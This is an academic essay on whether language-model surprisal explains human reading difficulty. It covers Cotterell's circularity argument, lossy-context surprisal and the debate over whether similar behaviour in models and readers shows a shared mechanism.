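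Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also object to how researchers choose models, but for a different reason. They argue that surprisal values from two models are interchangeable only if the models compute them in functionally equivalent ways, and that GPT-2 and Pythia do not. Cotterell replies that this objection would count against any measurement of an abstract theory, and that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues give no criterion by which a transformer is a black box and a probabilistic grammar is not. The proof holds whatever happens inside a model. Even if two models had identical inner workings, researchers would still need a reason to treat either one's probabilities as the reader's.

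### How much depends on the baseline

The constant of 0.59 applies to only one context. In a second context where the same three words have difficulties of 4, 5 and 6, the formula gives the same probabilities and surprisals as before, but the constant becomes 3.59. Every word is harder in the second context, and the whole difference is in this constant, the baseline difficulty that surprisal leaves out.

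A garden-path effect is a difference between two contexts at the same word, so a baseline that can take any value in any context can account for the whole effect without surprisal. Cotterell acknowledges that the proof needs a varying baseline, and says this is the natural way to state the theory because regressions already let control variables change the baseline. But those controls are a few quantities such as word length and position in the sentence, so they allow much less freedom than a separate constant for every context.

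With one fixed baseline, the theory does rule out one context being harder than another for every possible word, because the probabilities of all possible words must add up to 1 in each context. A model therefore could not reproduce the two sets of difficulties above.

But experiments hardly ever test this, because they measure only one or a few words in each context. Suppose the baseline is fixed at zero and "remained" has a difficulty of 1 in the control sentence and 4 in the garden-path sentence. A model can give it probabilities of 0.37 and 0.018 and spread the rest over words that nobody measured. A model can therefore match almost any garden-path data without a varying baseline, although the general theorem needs one. The remaining constraint is that the probabilities of the words tested in a single context can't add up to more than 1.

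### The corpus assumption

Cotterell argues that for two decades an unstated rule, the corpus assumption, limited which models researchers used. It says that the right model is the distribution that produced the text people write. Researchers can estimate that distribution without looking at reading times, so reading times could contradict the theory. The assumption also implies that as language models approach the true distribution of text, their surprisal should predict difficulty better.

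The inverse scaling described in the previous section contradicts this for reading times. Cotterell concludes that the corpus assumption is false, at least for the corpora that researchers use, and that nothing has replaced it. The assumption also leaves open which corpus to use. A model of newspaper prose and a model of internet forums approach different distributions, and neither distribution is obviously the reader's.

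The diagnosis is convincing for reading times but less so for the theory as a whole. Cotterell's evidence comes from reading times and brain imaging, whereas the fit to the N400 kept improving as the Pythia models got larger. Cotterell allows that the prediction might still hold for models trained on conversation rather than web text, and nobody has ruled this out. The inference also assumes that the largest models come close to the distribution of text, which is plausible but unproved.

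### Replies from bounded rationality and from Lakatos

A defender of surprisal theory could say that the corpus assumption is justified. If the mind is well adapted to its surroundings, a reader's expectations should match the statistics of the language, as far as limited memory and attention allow. On this view, large models fit reading times worse because they lack these limits. Cotterell accepts this reply but says that it concedes the main point, because it justifies the choice of model by something other than reading times. The defender also has to specify the limits in advance. Otherwise, they could attribute any mismatch to a limit chosen to fit the data.

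Another defence comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists never test a theory alone, but always together with auxiliary assumptions. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration would be empty if "force" meant whatever makes the equation true. It gains content from separate laws for gravity, springs and so on. When a prediction fails, scientists may adjust an auxiliary assumption, but Lakatos judged the adjustment by whether it went on to predict something new. Astronomers explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that there was another planet, and then found Neptune. They explained oddities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but never found the supposed planet, Vulcan.

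Cotterell thinks that work on surprisal currently looks more like the search for Vulcan, and cites the fine-tuned GPT-2 as an example. That seems a little harsh, because the fine-tuned model correctly predicted slowdowns for new sentences and, in part, for constructions it had not trained on. It also improved the fit to ordinary reading. These count as new predictions by Lakatos's standard, though they are modest and close to the training data, and the same method failed on relative clauses. It would be a stronger success if the model predicted a different kind of measurement, such as which words people supply in a cloze test after "The girl fed the lamb".

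### Lossy-context surprisal

Cotterell's preferred solution is to build the model from facts about readers that do not come from reading times. Lossy-context surprisal, which Futrell, Gibson and Levy proposed in 2020, does this with memory. The reader predicts the next word from an imperfect memory $m$ of the context, and has to allow for every full context $c$ that could have left that memory behind:

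$$S(w \mid m) = -\log \sum_c P(c \mid m)\, P(w \mid c)$$

Researchers average surprisal over the different memories a reader might have of the context. In "The fact that the doctor who the lawyer distrusted cured the patient was surprising", a reader who has forgotten "The fact that" will expect the sentence to end after "patient", so "was" is surprising. A model with perfect memory still predicts a verb there.

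Hahn, Futrell and colleagues developed this idea in 2022. In their version, readers have limited memory and keep the words that will make later words least surprising on average. Cotterell reports that this model's predictions for nested clauses of this kind differed sharply from those of ordinary surprisal, and that three experiments confirmed the model's predictions. The model can avoid the circularity because its rule for forgetting comes from a calculation about efficient memory. Choosing a forgetting rate to fit reading times would only move the circularity from the language model to the account of memory. The solution is still partial because GPT-2 supplies the underlying probabilities.

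The model can also be specified independently in other ways. Timkey and Linzen's network has a single attention head, which builds a memory limit into its architecture. The BabyLM project trains models on the kind and amount of language that a child encounters. With so little text, though, a model's predictions depend heavily on its architecture, so the choice of architecture needs its own justification. It is also not obvious that adult readers' expectations follow the statistics of what they heard as children.

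Forgetting does not seem to explain garden paths. Timkey, Huang and colleagues included two lossy-context models in their comparison, and these underestimated rereading about as badly as the other models. An invented example suggests why. Suppose that "remained" has a surprisal of 6 bits after "The girl who was fed the lamb" and 10 bits after "The girl fed the lamb", and that readers forget "who was" one time in ten. A reader who remembers only "The girl fed the lamb" gives a 5 per cent chance that "who was" had been there, which lowers the surprisal of "remained" from 10 bits to 9.2. In the control sentence, which contains "who was", the average surprisal rises from 6 bits to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9.2 = 6.3 bits. Forgetting makes the two sentences more alike, so the garden-path effect shrinks from 4 bits to 2.9.

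## Whether similar behaviour shows a shared mechanism

Suppose that a future language model's surprisal matched human data everywhere, garden-path sentences included. It would be tempting to conclude that the model processes sentences as people do. Written out, the inference is:

1. Readers and language models show the same effects, so the words that slow readers are the words to which the model gives a low probability.
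2. The best explanation of this match is that both process sentences by the same mechanism.
3. Readers and language models therefore probably share a mechanism.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, calls a looser version of this the "argument from amazingness", which holds that if a system does something so human so well, it must work in a human way inside.

The garden-path and role-reversal experiments show that the first premise is only partly true of current models. Even if it were completely true, the inference would be open to doubt, because the second premise depends on how well other explanations account for the similarity. Models and people may have learned the same statistics of text. The rule that links the model to the human data may be so flexible that a match was likely even without a shared mechanism, or the measurement may be too coarse to reveal a difference.

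### What a shared mechanism would be

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why it solves it. The algorithmic level is the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level is the physical form they take. For a reader who has reached "He spread the warm bread with", the problem might be to judge how likely each possible next word is. One algorithm would keep several analyses of the sentence and drop those that fail, while another would compare each new word with all the earlier ones. Neurons or computer chips could in principle run either algorithm.

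The claim that people and language models share a mechanism is about the algorithmic level, meaning the steps by which each processes language. Brains and chips differ at the implementational level, and surprisal theory has always been a theory of the computational level. So researchers who infer a shared mechanism from a good fit between surprisal and human data are using evidence about the computational level to draw a conclusion about the algorithmic level.

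*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. It also mentions proposals to divide the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the "cognitive architecture" it runs on. Pylyshyn (1984) relies on this division in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*. The functional architecture is the set of operations that a system can carry out in a single step. For example, a program that fetches an item by name in one step can't run directly on a machine that has to search along a tape for it.

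Pylyshyn calls two programs weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same architecture. Resnik mentions an example of two programs that are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Both compute Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). One program starts at the beginning of the sequence and adds its way up. To find the 30th number, the other works out the 29th and 28th separately, each by the same method, and so repeats a lot of work.

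| Number to find | Additions, working up | Additions, working back |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 18 | 6,764 |
| 30th | 28 | 832,039 |

The two programs give identical answers, so we can only tell which one is running by timing it. The first program takes about one and a half times as long to compute the 30th number as the 20th, while the second takes 123 times as long. This is why Pylyshyn values reaction times. If two processes slow down in the same way as the input changes, they are "complexity equivalent", which he thinks comes close to using the same algorithm.

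He offers this as a provisional criterion and says that no method can guarantee the right architecture. Evidence of an intermediate step shows that a process is more complex than a theory supposed, but a lack of such evidence doesn't show that the theory has found every step. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes the stronger objection that processing times and people's reports of their own thinking can't decide between computational models unless each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how long the mind's basic operations take, whereas the stopwatch example works because every addition takes about the same time.

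Reading-time studies don't provide the evidence that Pylyshyn wanted, because they don't compare people's reading times with the time a language model takes. GPT-2 Small does the same amount of computation for an improbable token as for a probable one, because every token passes through the same twelve layers. Timing the model would therefore show no surprisal effect. Researchers instead compare reading times with surprisal, which is calculated from the model's output, so a good fit is evidence about what the two systems compute but little evidence about the steps they use. Studies that treat a model's layers as stages of reading come closer to Pylyshyn's idea, but they have to assume that a layer's depth corresponds to when a person does the equivalent processing.

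### Block's machine and Block's Martians

Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next line. It would converse as well as the people who compiled the list, although it only looks up replies. Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent. Some philosophers disagree, but the comparison between language models and human readers relies only on the weaker point that two systems can match in all their actual and possible behaviour and still work differently inside.

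Block also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as humans do, but whose underlying mechanisms turn out to be very different. Perhaps humans draw inferences directly from English sentences, while Martians first translate them into a logical language that makes the rules of inference simpler. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. Evidence that language models process sentences differently from people would therefore not settle whether they understand language.

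His example of how short exchanges mislead is a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The programmer's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The example illustrates how readily people infer a human-like process from human-like sentences. It does not show that the abilities of today's models, which do far more, are an illusion.

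### Other explanations of the match

Language models learn from human-written text, which is much like the language people learn from, so both could treat rare words and odd combinations as unusual, however they use that information. Simulations by Slaats and Martin show how much of surprisal can remain without any knowledge of sentence structure.

They wrote a small grammar with 27 words and trained a recurrent network on sentences it generated, such as "the farmer that finds a toddler loves a scientist". They then trained other networks on altered versions of the language and tested all of them on the same new sentences from the original grammar.

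| Training sentences | Mean surprisal in the test (bits) | Correlation with the first network's surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.86 | |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 2.88 | 0.92 |
| Three words made twice as common as others of their kind | 1.91 | 0.84 |
| Verb placed after its object | 3.29 | 0.44 |

The network trained on shuffled sentences had no way to learn who loves whom. Its surprisal was a bit higher on average, but it varied across the test words almost exactly as the first network's did. Slaats and Martin repeated the comparison with networks trained on 700,000 words of English film and television subtitles, and the correlation between their surprisal values was 0.91. They conclude that much of the variation in surprisal comes from how common each word is. Human data that correlated well with the first network's surprisal would probably correlate with the second's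 too.

Next they asked whether a sequence of surprisal values reveals the structure of the language it came from. They trained a classifier to tell English from Spanish using only these values. Given ten consecutive values, rounded to one decimal place, it was right 68 per cent of the time when the values came from networks trained on normal sentences and 82 per cent when they came from networks trained on shuffled ones, so it evidently did not rely on structure. This result is weaker than the first, because English and Spanish have fairly similar sentence structure and the classifier could use word frequencies as an easier clue.

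Neither simulation includes human data, and Slaats and Martin present them as illustrations. The usual control for word frequency removes much of what the shuffled network shares with the normal one. The simulations therefore give a strong reason to avoid drawing much of a conclusion from a raw correlation, but a weaker reason to doubt the effects that remain after that control.

A Dutch example addresses a different weakness. A model that uses only the two previous words gave these surprisals to the noun after "There lay a":

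| Sentence, translated from Dutch | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|
| There lay a man in the street | 7.1 |
| There lay a goldfish in the street | 15.4 |
| There lay a men in the street | 14.9 |
| There lay a goldfishes in the street | 21.9 |

"A goldfish" and "a men" are about equally surprising, but the first is grammatical and describes something unusual, while the second is ungrammatical. A better language model would probably give these two different surprisals, but it would still give equal surprisal to other pairs of words that are unexpected for different reasons, because surprisal is a single number. Slaats and Martin add that prediction doesn't require understanding. A visitor who passes the same three-word sign every day in a foreign country can learn to predict the third word from the first two without knowing what any of them mean.

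They also explain why surprisal tends to beat predictors based on grammar. A researcher building a grammatical predictor has to choose a theory of syntax and a parsing strategy, and usually has to assume that readers never misparse. A mistake in any of these choices lowers the fit. Surprisal comes from the data and reflects syntax along with everything else that affects which word comes next. Its better fit is therefore weak evidence that readers use probability in place of grammar. They propose that probability is a cue that helps readers find phrase boundaries, and that a separate process puts the phrases together.

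The second rival explanation is that the linking hypothesis is flexible. Cotterell proved that some language model fits practically any pattern of difficulty. In practice, researchers can also choose the model, the layer, the amount of context and the quantity to compare, such as surprisal, attention entropy or the change in a network's internal state. Suppose a researcher tried three quantities at each of twelve layers, with a 5 per cent threshold and no real relation in the data. If the 36 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 84 per cent. Tests in a real study are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but a match found by such a search is still much weaker evidence than one that researchers predicted beforehand.

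The third problem is that the measurements are coarse, so two quite different processes can produce the same reading time or the same average N400. A good overall fit can also hide differences, as Krieger and colleagues found with the N400. Brain imaging does not solve the problem. In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott points out that measuring changes in blood oxygen across a region falls far short of describing how neurons together produce comprehension.

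### Do hard problems force similar solutions?

Block's lookup machine could not exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only a tiny fraction of them were sensible, nobody could store enough for an hour's conversation. Real systems have limited resources, which rules out most of the mechanisms a philosopher can imagine. This gives some support to the view that similar behaviour comes from a shared mechanism.

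Writing in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that such models can serve as "model systems", which scientists study to learn about something harder to examine. They say the models don't replace theories of language.

Those who argue for a shared mechanism cite vision as a precedent. In 1959, neuroscientists discovered that some cells in the visual system respond to edges. In 1996, researchers showed that an artificial network develops edge detectors when it has to represent images accurately with only a few units active. Engineers later built a large network to classify photographs, without intending to model the brain. When other researchers trained a network of that type to recognise objects, its early layers developed edge detectors and its later layers matched later stages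 of processing in the primate brain.

To explain this success, Futrell and Mahowald borrow the "contravariance principle" from Cao and Yamins. An easy problem, such as sorting a list, has many solutions. A solution to a hard problem has to satisfy many competing constraints at once, so there are probably few of them, and different systems that solve the problem should end up alike. Vision is hard because it has to be fast, reliable and unaffected by changes in lighting. Futrell and Mahowald cite octopuses and their relatives, which evolved their visual systems separately from primates, as another case of convergence. Using language is also hard, because a speaker has to store a vocabulary and cope with new situations, all quickly. Futrell and Mahowald therefore expect some common ground between brains and transformers, such as the resemblance between attention and cue-based retrieval. They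 accept that the picture is less clear than in vision, partly because researchers can't get detailed recordings of neurons processing language from animals.

In a commentary, Resnik replies that a scientific model must have parts and relations that correspond to those of the real system, and that language models don't qualify at any of Marr's levels.

Resnik thinks language models and brains obviously differ at the implementational level, since the engineers behind today's networks gave up on biological resemblance long ago. At the algorithmic level, he doubts the argument that systems solving the same problem converge on the same solution. Language, unlike object recognition, divides into very different subproblems. Evolution also provides counterexamples, since sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Medical researchers choose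 animals because they already know that the relevant mechanism is shared, but nobody has that kind of prior evidence for language models. For example, researchers use mice to study tumours because mice share cancer-related pathways with humans, and ferrets to study influenza because their lungs resemble ours.

Resnik objects at the computational level that evolution patches old parts together, so there is no reason to expect it to produce one elegant principle such as prediction. Anyone who proposes such a principle still has to connect it to a biologically plausible process that runs in real time.

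He recommends language models as tools that can estimate the probabilities a theory of reading needs, generate plausible continuations of a sentence, or supply world knowledge to a model built on other principles. None of these uses requires the language model to work like a person. Hahn and colleagues used GPT-2 this way in their work on forgetting.

Resnik also asks readers to imagine two aliens, the products of billions of years of separate evolution, who arrive on Earth. Within a year they absorb nearly everything ever written, become wonderful conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He asks why anyone would expect those brains to use the same mechanisms as ours.

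Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept this as a good picture of the current situation but don't share the intuition. They think psycholinguists have exaggerated the division of language into subproblems, and they cite experiments from the 1990s in which people seemed to process several kinds of linguistic information together. They also draw a different lesson from the shark analogy. If dolphins were scientists studying how to catch prey, and they came across some sharks that were easy to examine, they would learn a lot. They would have to question their assumptions about what the task requires, and they could ask whether the two mechanisms are alike at some more abstract level.

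This is a good reason to study language models, but it removes much of the support for inferring a shared mechanism from similar behaviour. Researchers can learn about dolphins by studying sharks even though the mechanisms differ. Futrell and Mahowald also say that convergence may be possible in theory without happening in fact, and that researchers have to check. On whether similar behaviour shows a shared mechanism, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. They differ mainly in how likely they thought convergence was before looking at the evidence.

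The contravariance principle is plausible, but it applies only if the two systems face the same constraints. Both must handle new sentences, but many of their other constraints differ. Readers have limited memory and want to know what the writer means, whereas GPT-2 has access to everything in its context window and was trained only to predict the next token. Even two transformers need not converge, since GPT-2 and Pythia reach similar probabilities through different intermediate steps. Futrell and Mahowald could answer that these are weak models and that better ones would converge. If so, models should become more like readers as they get better at language. As the Pythia models got better, their fit to the N400 improved, but their fit to reading times got worse.

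Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language because they capture its "modal structure", roughly what is and isn't possible in it. In their view, a model can do this without revealing all the causes or mechanisms. One can therefore reject both Resnik's claim that language models are only tools and the inference from behaviour to mechanism.

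### An earlier theory of difficulty

Nair and Phillips, in another commentary, compare surprisal theory with the derivational theory of complexity, a 1960s theory that psychologists now mention mostly as a warning. Linguists at the time described many sentences as the result of grammatical transformations, such as the one that turns an active sentence into a passive. The theory held that a sentence was harder to process the more transformations it had gone through. Some early results fitted this, but others did not. In a well-known counterexample, the theory predicts that "The boy was bitten" is harder than "The boy was bitten by someone", because deleting the last two words takes an extra step, but people don't find it harder.

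Nair and Phillips see surprisal theory as taking the same approach as the older theory. Both relate one overall measure of difficulty to one overall measure of linguistic complexity, but surprisal theory works word by word and uses probability as its measure of complexity. Predictability effects in a language model can come only from probabilities, but in people they may have other sources. After the older theory failed, psycholinguists learned more from controlled experiments on illusions, failed predictions and what happens when a word is delayed, which all bear on the algorithm people use. Nair and Phillips want language models to supply probabilities to theories of that algorithm.

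The comparison's logic is fair, but it slightly understates surprisal's success. Surprisal predicts reading times in many languages and in very large datasets, which the older theory never did. It may become a permanent part of a theory of reading, but its success would still be no better a guide to the steps readers take than the number of transformations was.

### How much each kind of evidence would count

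Evidence supports a shared mechanism to the extent that it would be unlikely if the mechanisms were different. In the usual notation, with $E$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{shared}\mid E)}{P(\text{different}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{different})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{shared})}{P(E\mid\text{different})}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the mechanism is shared. A finding that has a probability of 0.95 if the mechanism is shared and 0.8 if it isn't raises that chance only to 23 per cent. A finding with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 raises it to 71 per cent, although a shared mechanism would produce it only half the time. By this standard, average fit is the weakest evidence, and controlled contrasts, shared errors, time course and interventions are progressively stronger.

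Like the first finding, a model's average fit to reading times over ordinary text is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Any system that has learned which words are common and which go together will correlate with reading times, even a table of word pairs.

Controlled contrasts rule out some of these simple explanations. Futrell and Mahowald describe the standard test of subject-verb agreement, which compares "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The keys to the cabinet is". The context is the same, so plausibility can't explain a preference for "are". Counts of sequences shorter than five words can't explain it either, because "keys" is too far from the verb. GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every case with a plural subject and 79 per cent of those with a singular one. People get about 85 per cent right. But any system that has learned English will tend to choose the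 correct verb, whatever its method, because the grammar requires it.

A match between a model and readers is also stronger evidence when the experiment has more conditions. If an experiment compares two sentences, a model with nothing in common with readers will put them in the right order half the time. With four sentences that all differ, it will do so by chance one time in 24. The menu and axe experiments in German were informative partly because they had several conditions and two brain components to match.

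Shared errors are better evidence of a shared mechanism because the language itself doesn't require them. Similarly, a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same strange mistakes, but not when they give the same correct answers. Pylyshyn gives the example of research on children's subtraction, in which seemingly careless errors turned out to follow from detailed faulty rules. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will say that 52 − 17 = 45 and that 81 − 36 = 55. The correct answers, 35 and 45, would reveal much less about the child's method.

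In reading, the corresponding cases are agreement errors, such as "The slogan on the posters were", and the implausible sentence about the butler who shattered the letter. The main worry is that a model may have copied such errors from its training text, as GPT-2 may partly have done with agreement. The model also has to succeed where people succeed, and the models Zhang and colleagues tested did not do so with the misplaced "ever".

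**Time course** is the most direct evidence about the algorithm. Text statistics measure how unexpected a word is but not when each part of the processing happens, so they can't by themselves explain why one effect appears 400 milliseconds after a word and another at 800. If a model predicted the order and rough spacing of such effects, the match would be hard to explain by text statistics alone. Today's models have no natural time scale, however, and a researcher who matches layers to milliseconds after seeing the data can choose a mapping that fits, which is the kind of flexibility that timing evidence was supposed to remove. The gap between time course and shared errors is therefore smaller than the other gaps in the ranking. A very unusual shared error could be stronger evidence than a loose match between layers and brain responses.

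Intervening on both the model and people would give the strongest evidence of a shared mechanism. If one component of the model handles retrieval, damaging it should cause a specific pattern of errors and leave other abilities intact. If people have a corresponding component, disrupting it, for instance by having them hold a list of nouns in memory while they read, should cause the same pattern. Different mechanisms could fail in the same selective way, but that would be quite a coincidence.

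So far, almost all the interventions have been on models rather than people. Ryu's ablations, for example, showed which heads GPT-2 depends on, but they leave open whether readers have anything similar. Researchers can also control what a model is trained on. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which networks learned only from sentences whose subject and verb were next to each other. The networks still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", so they had not simply learned to match the verb with the nearest noun. Researchers cannot restrict a child's experience in this way, or switch off part of a reader's memory and then restore it, and Trott notes that psycholinguists have no animal they could study instead.

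Researchers can still find a mechanism in a network, work out what else it implies and test that on people. In a 2021 study cited by Futrell and Mahowald, Lakretz and colleagues found that a recurrent network trained to predict words kept track of singular and plural with very few specialised units. This arrangement should fail when one long-distance agreement is nested inside another, and the network did fail there. People also made more errors on such sentences, as the researchers had predicted from the network's mechanism, and their overall pattern of errors resembled the network's. But on the hardest nested sentences people still did better than chance, while the network did worse. This difference suggests that people have some way of handling these sentences that the network lacked.
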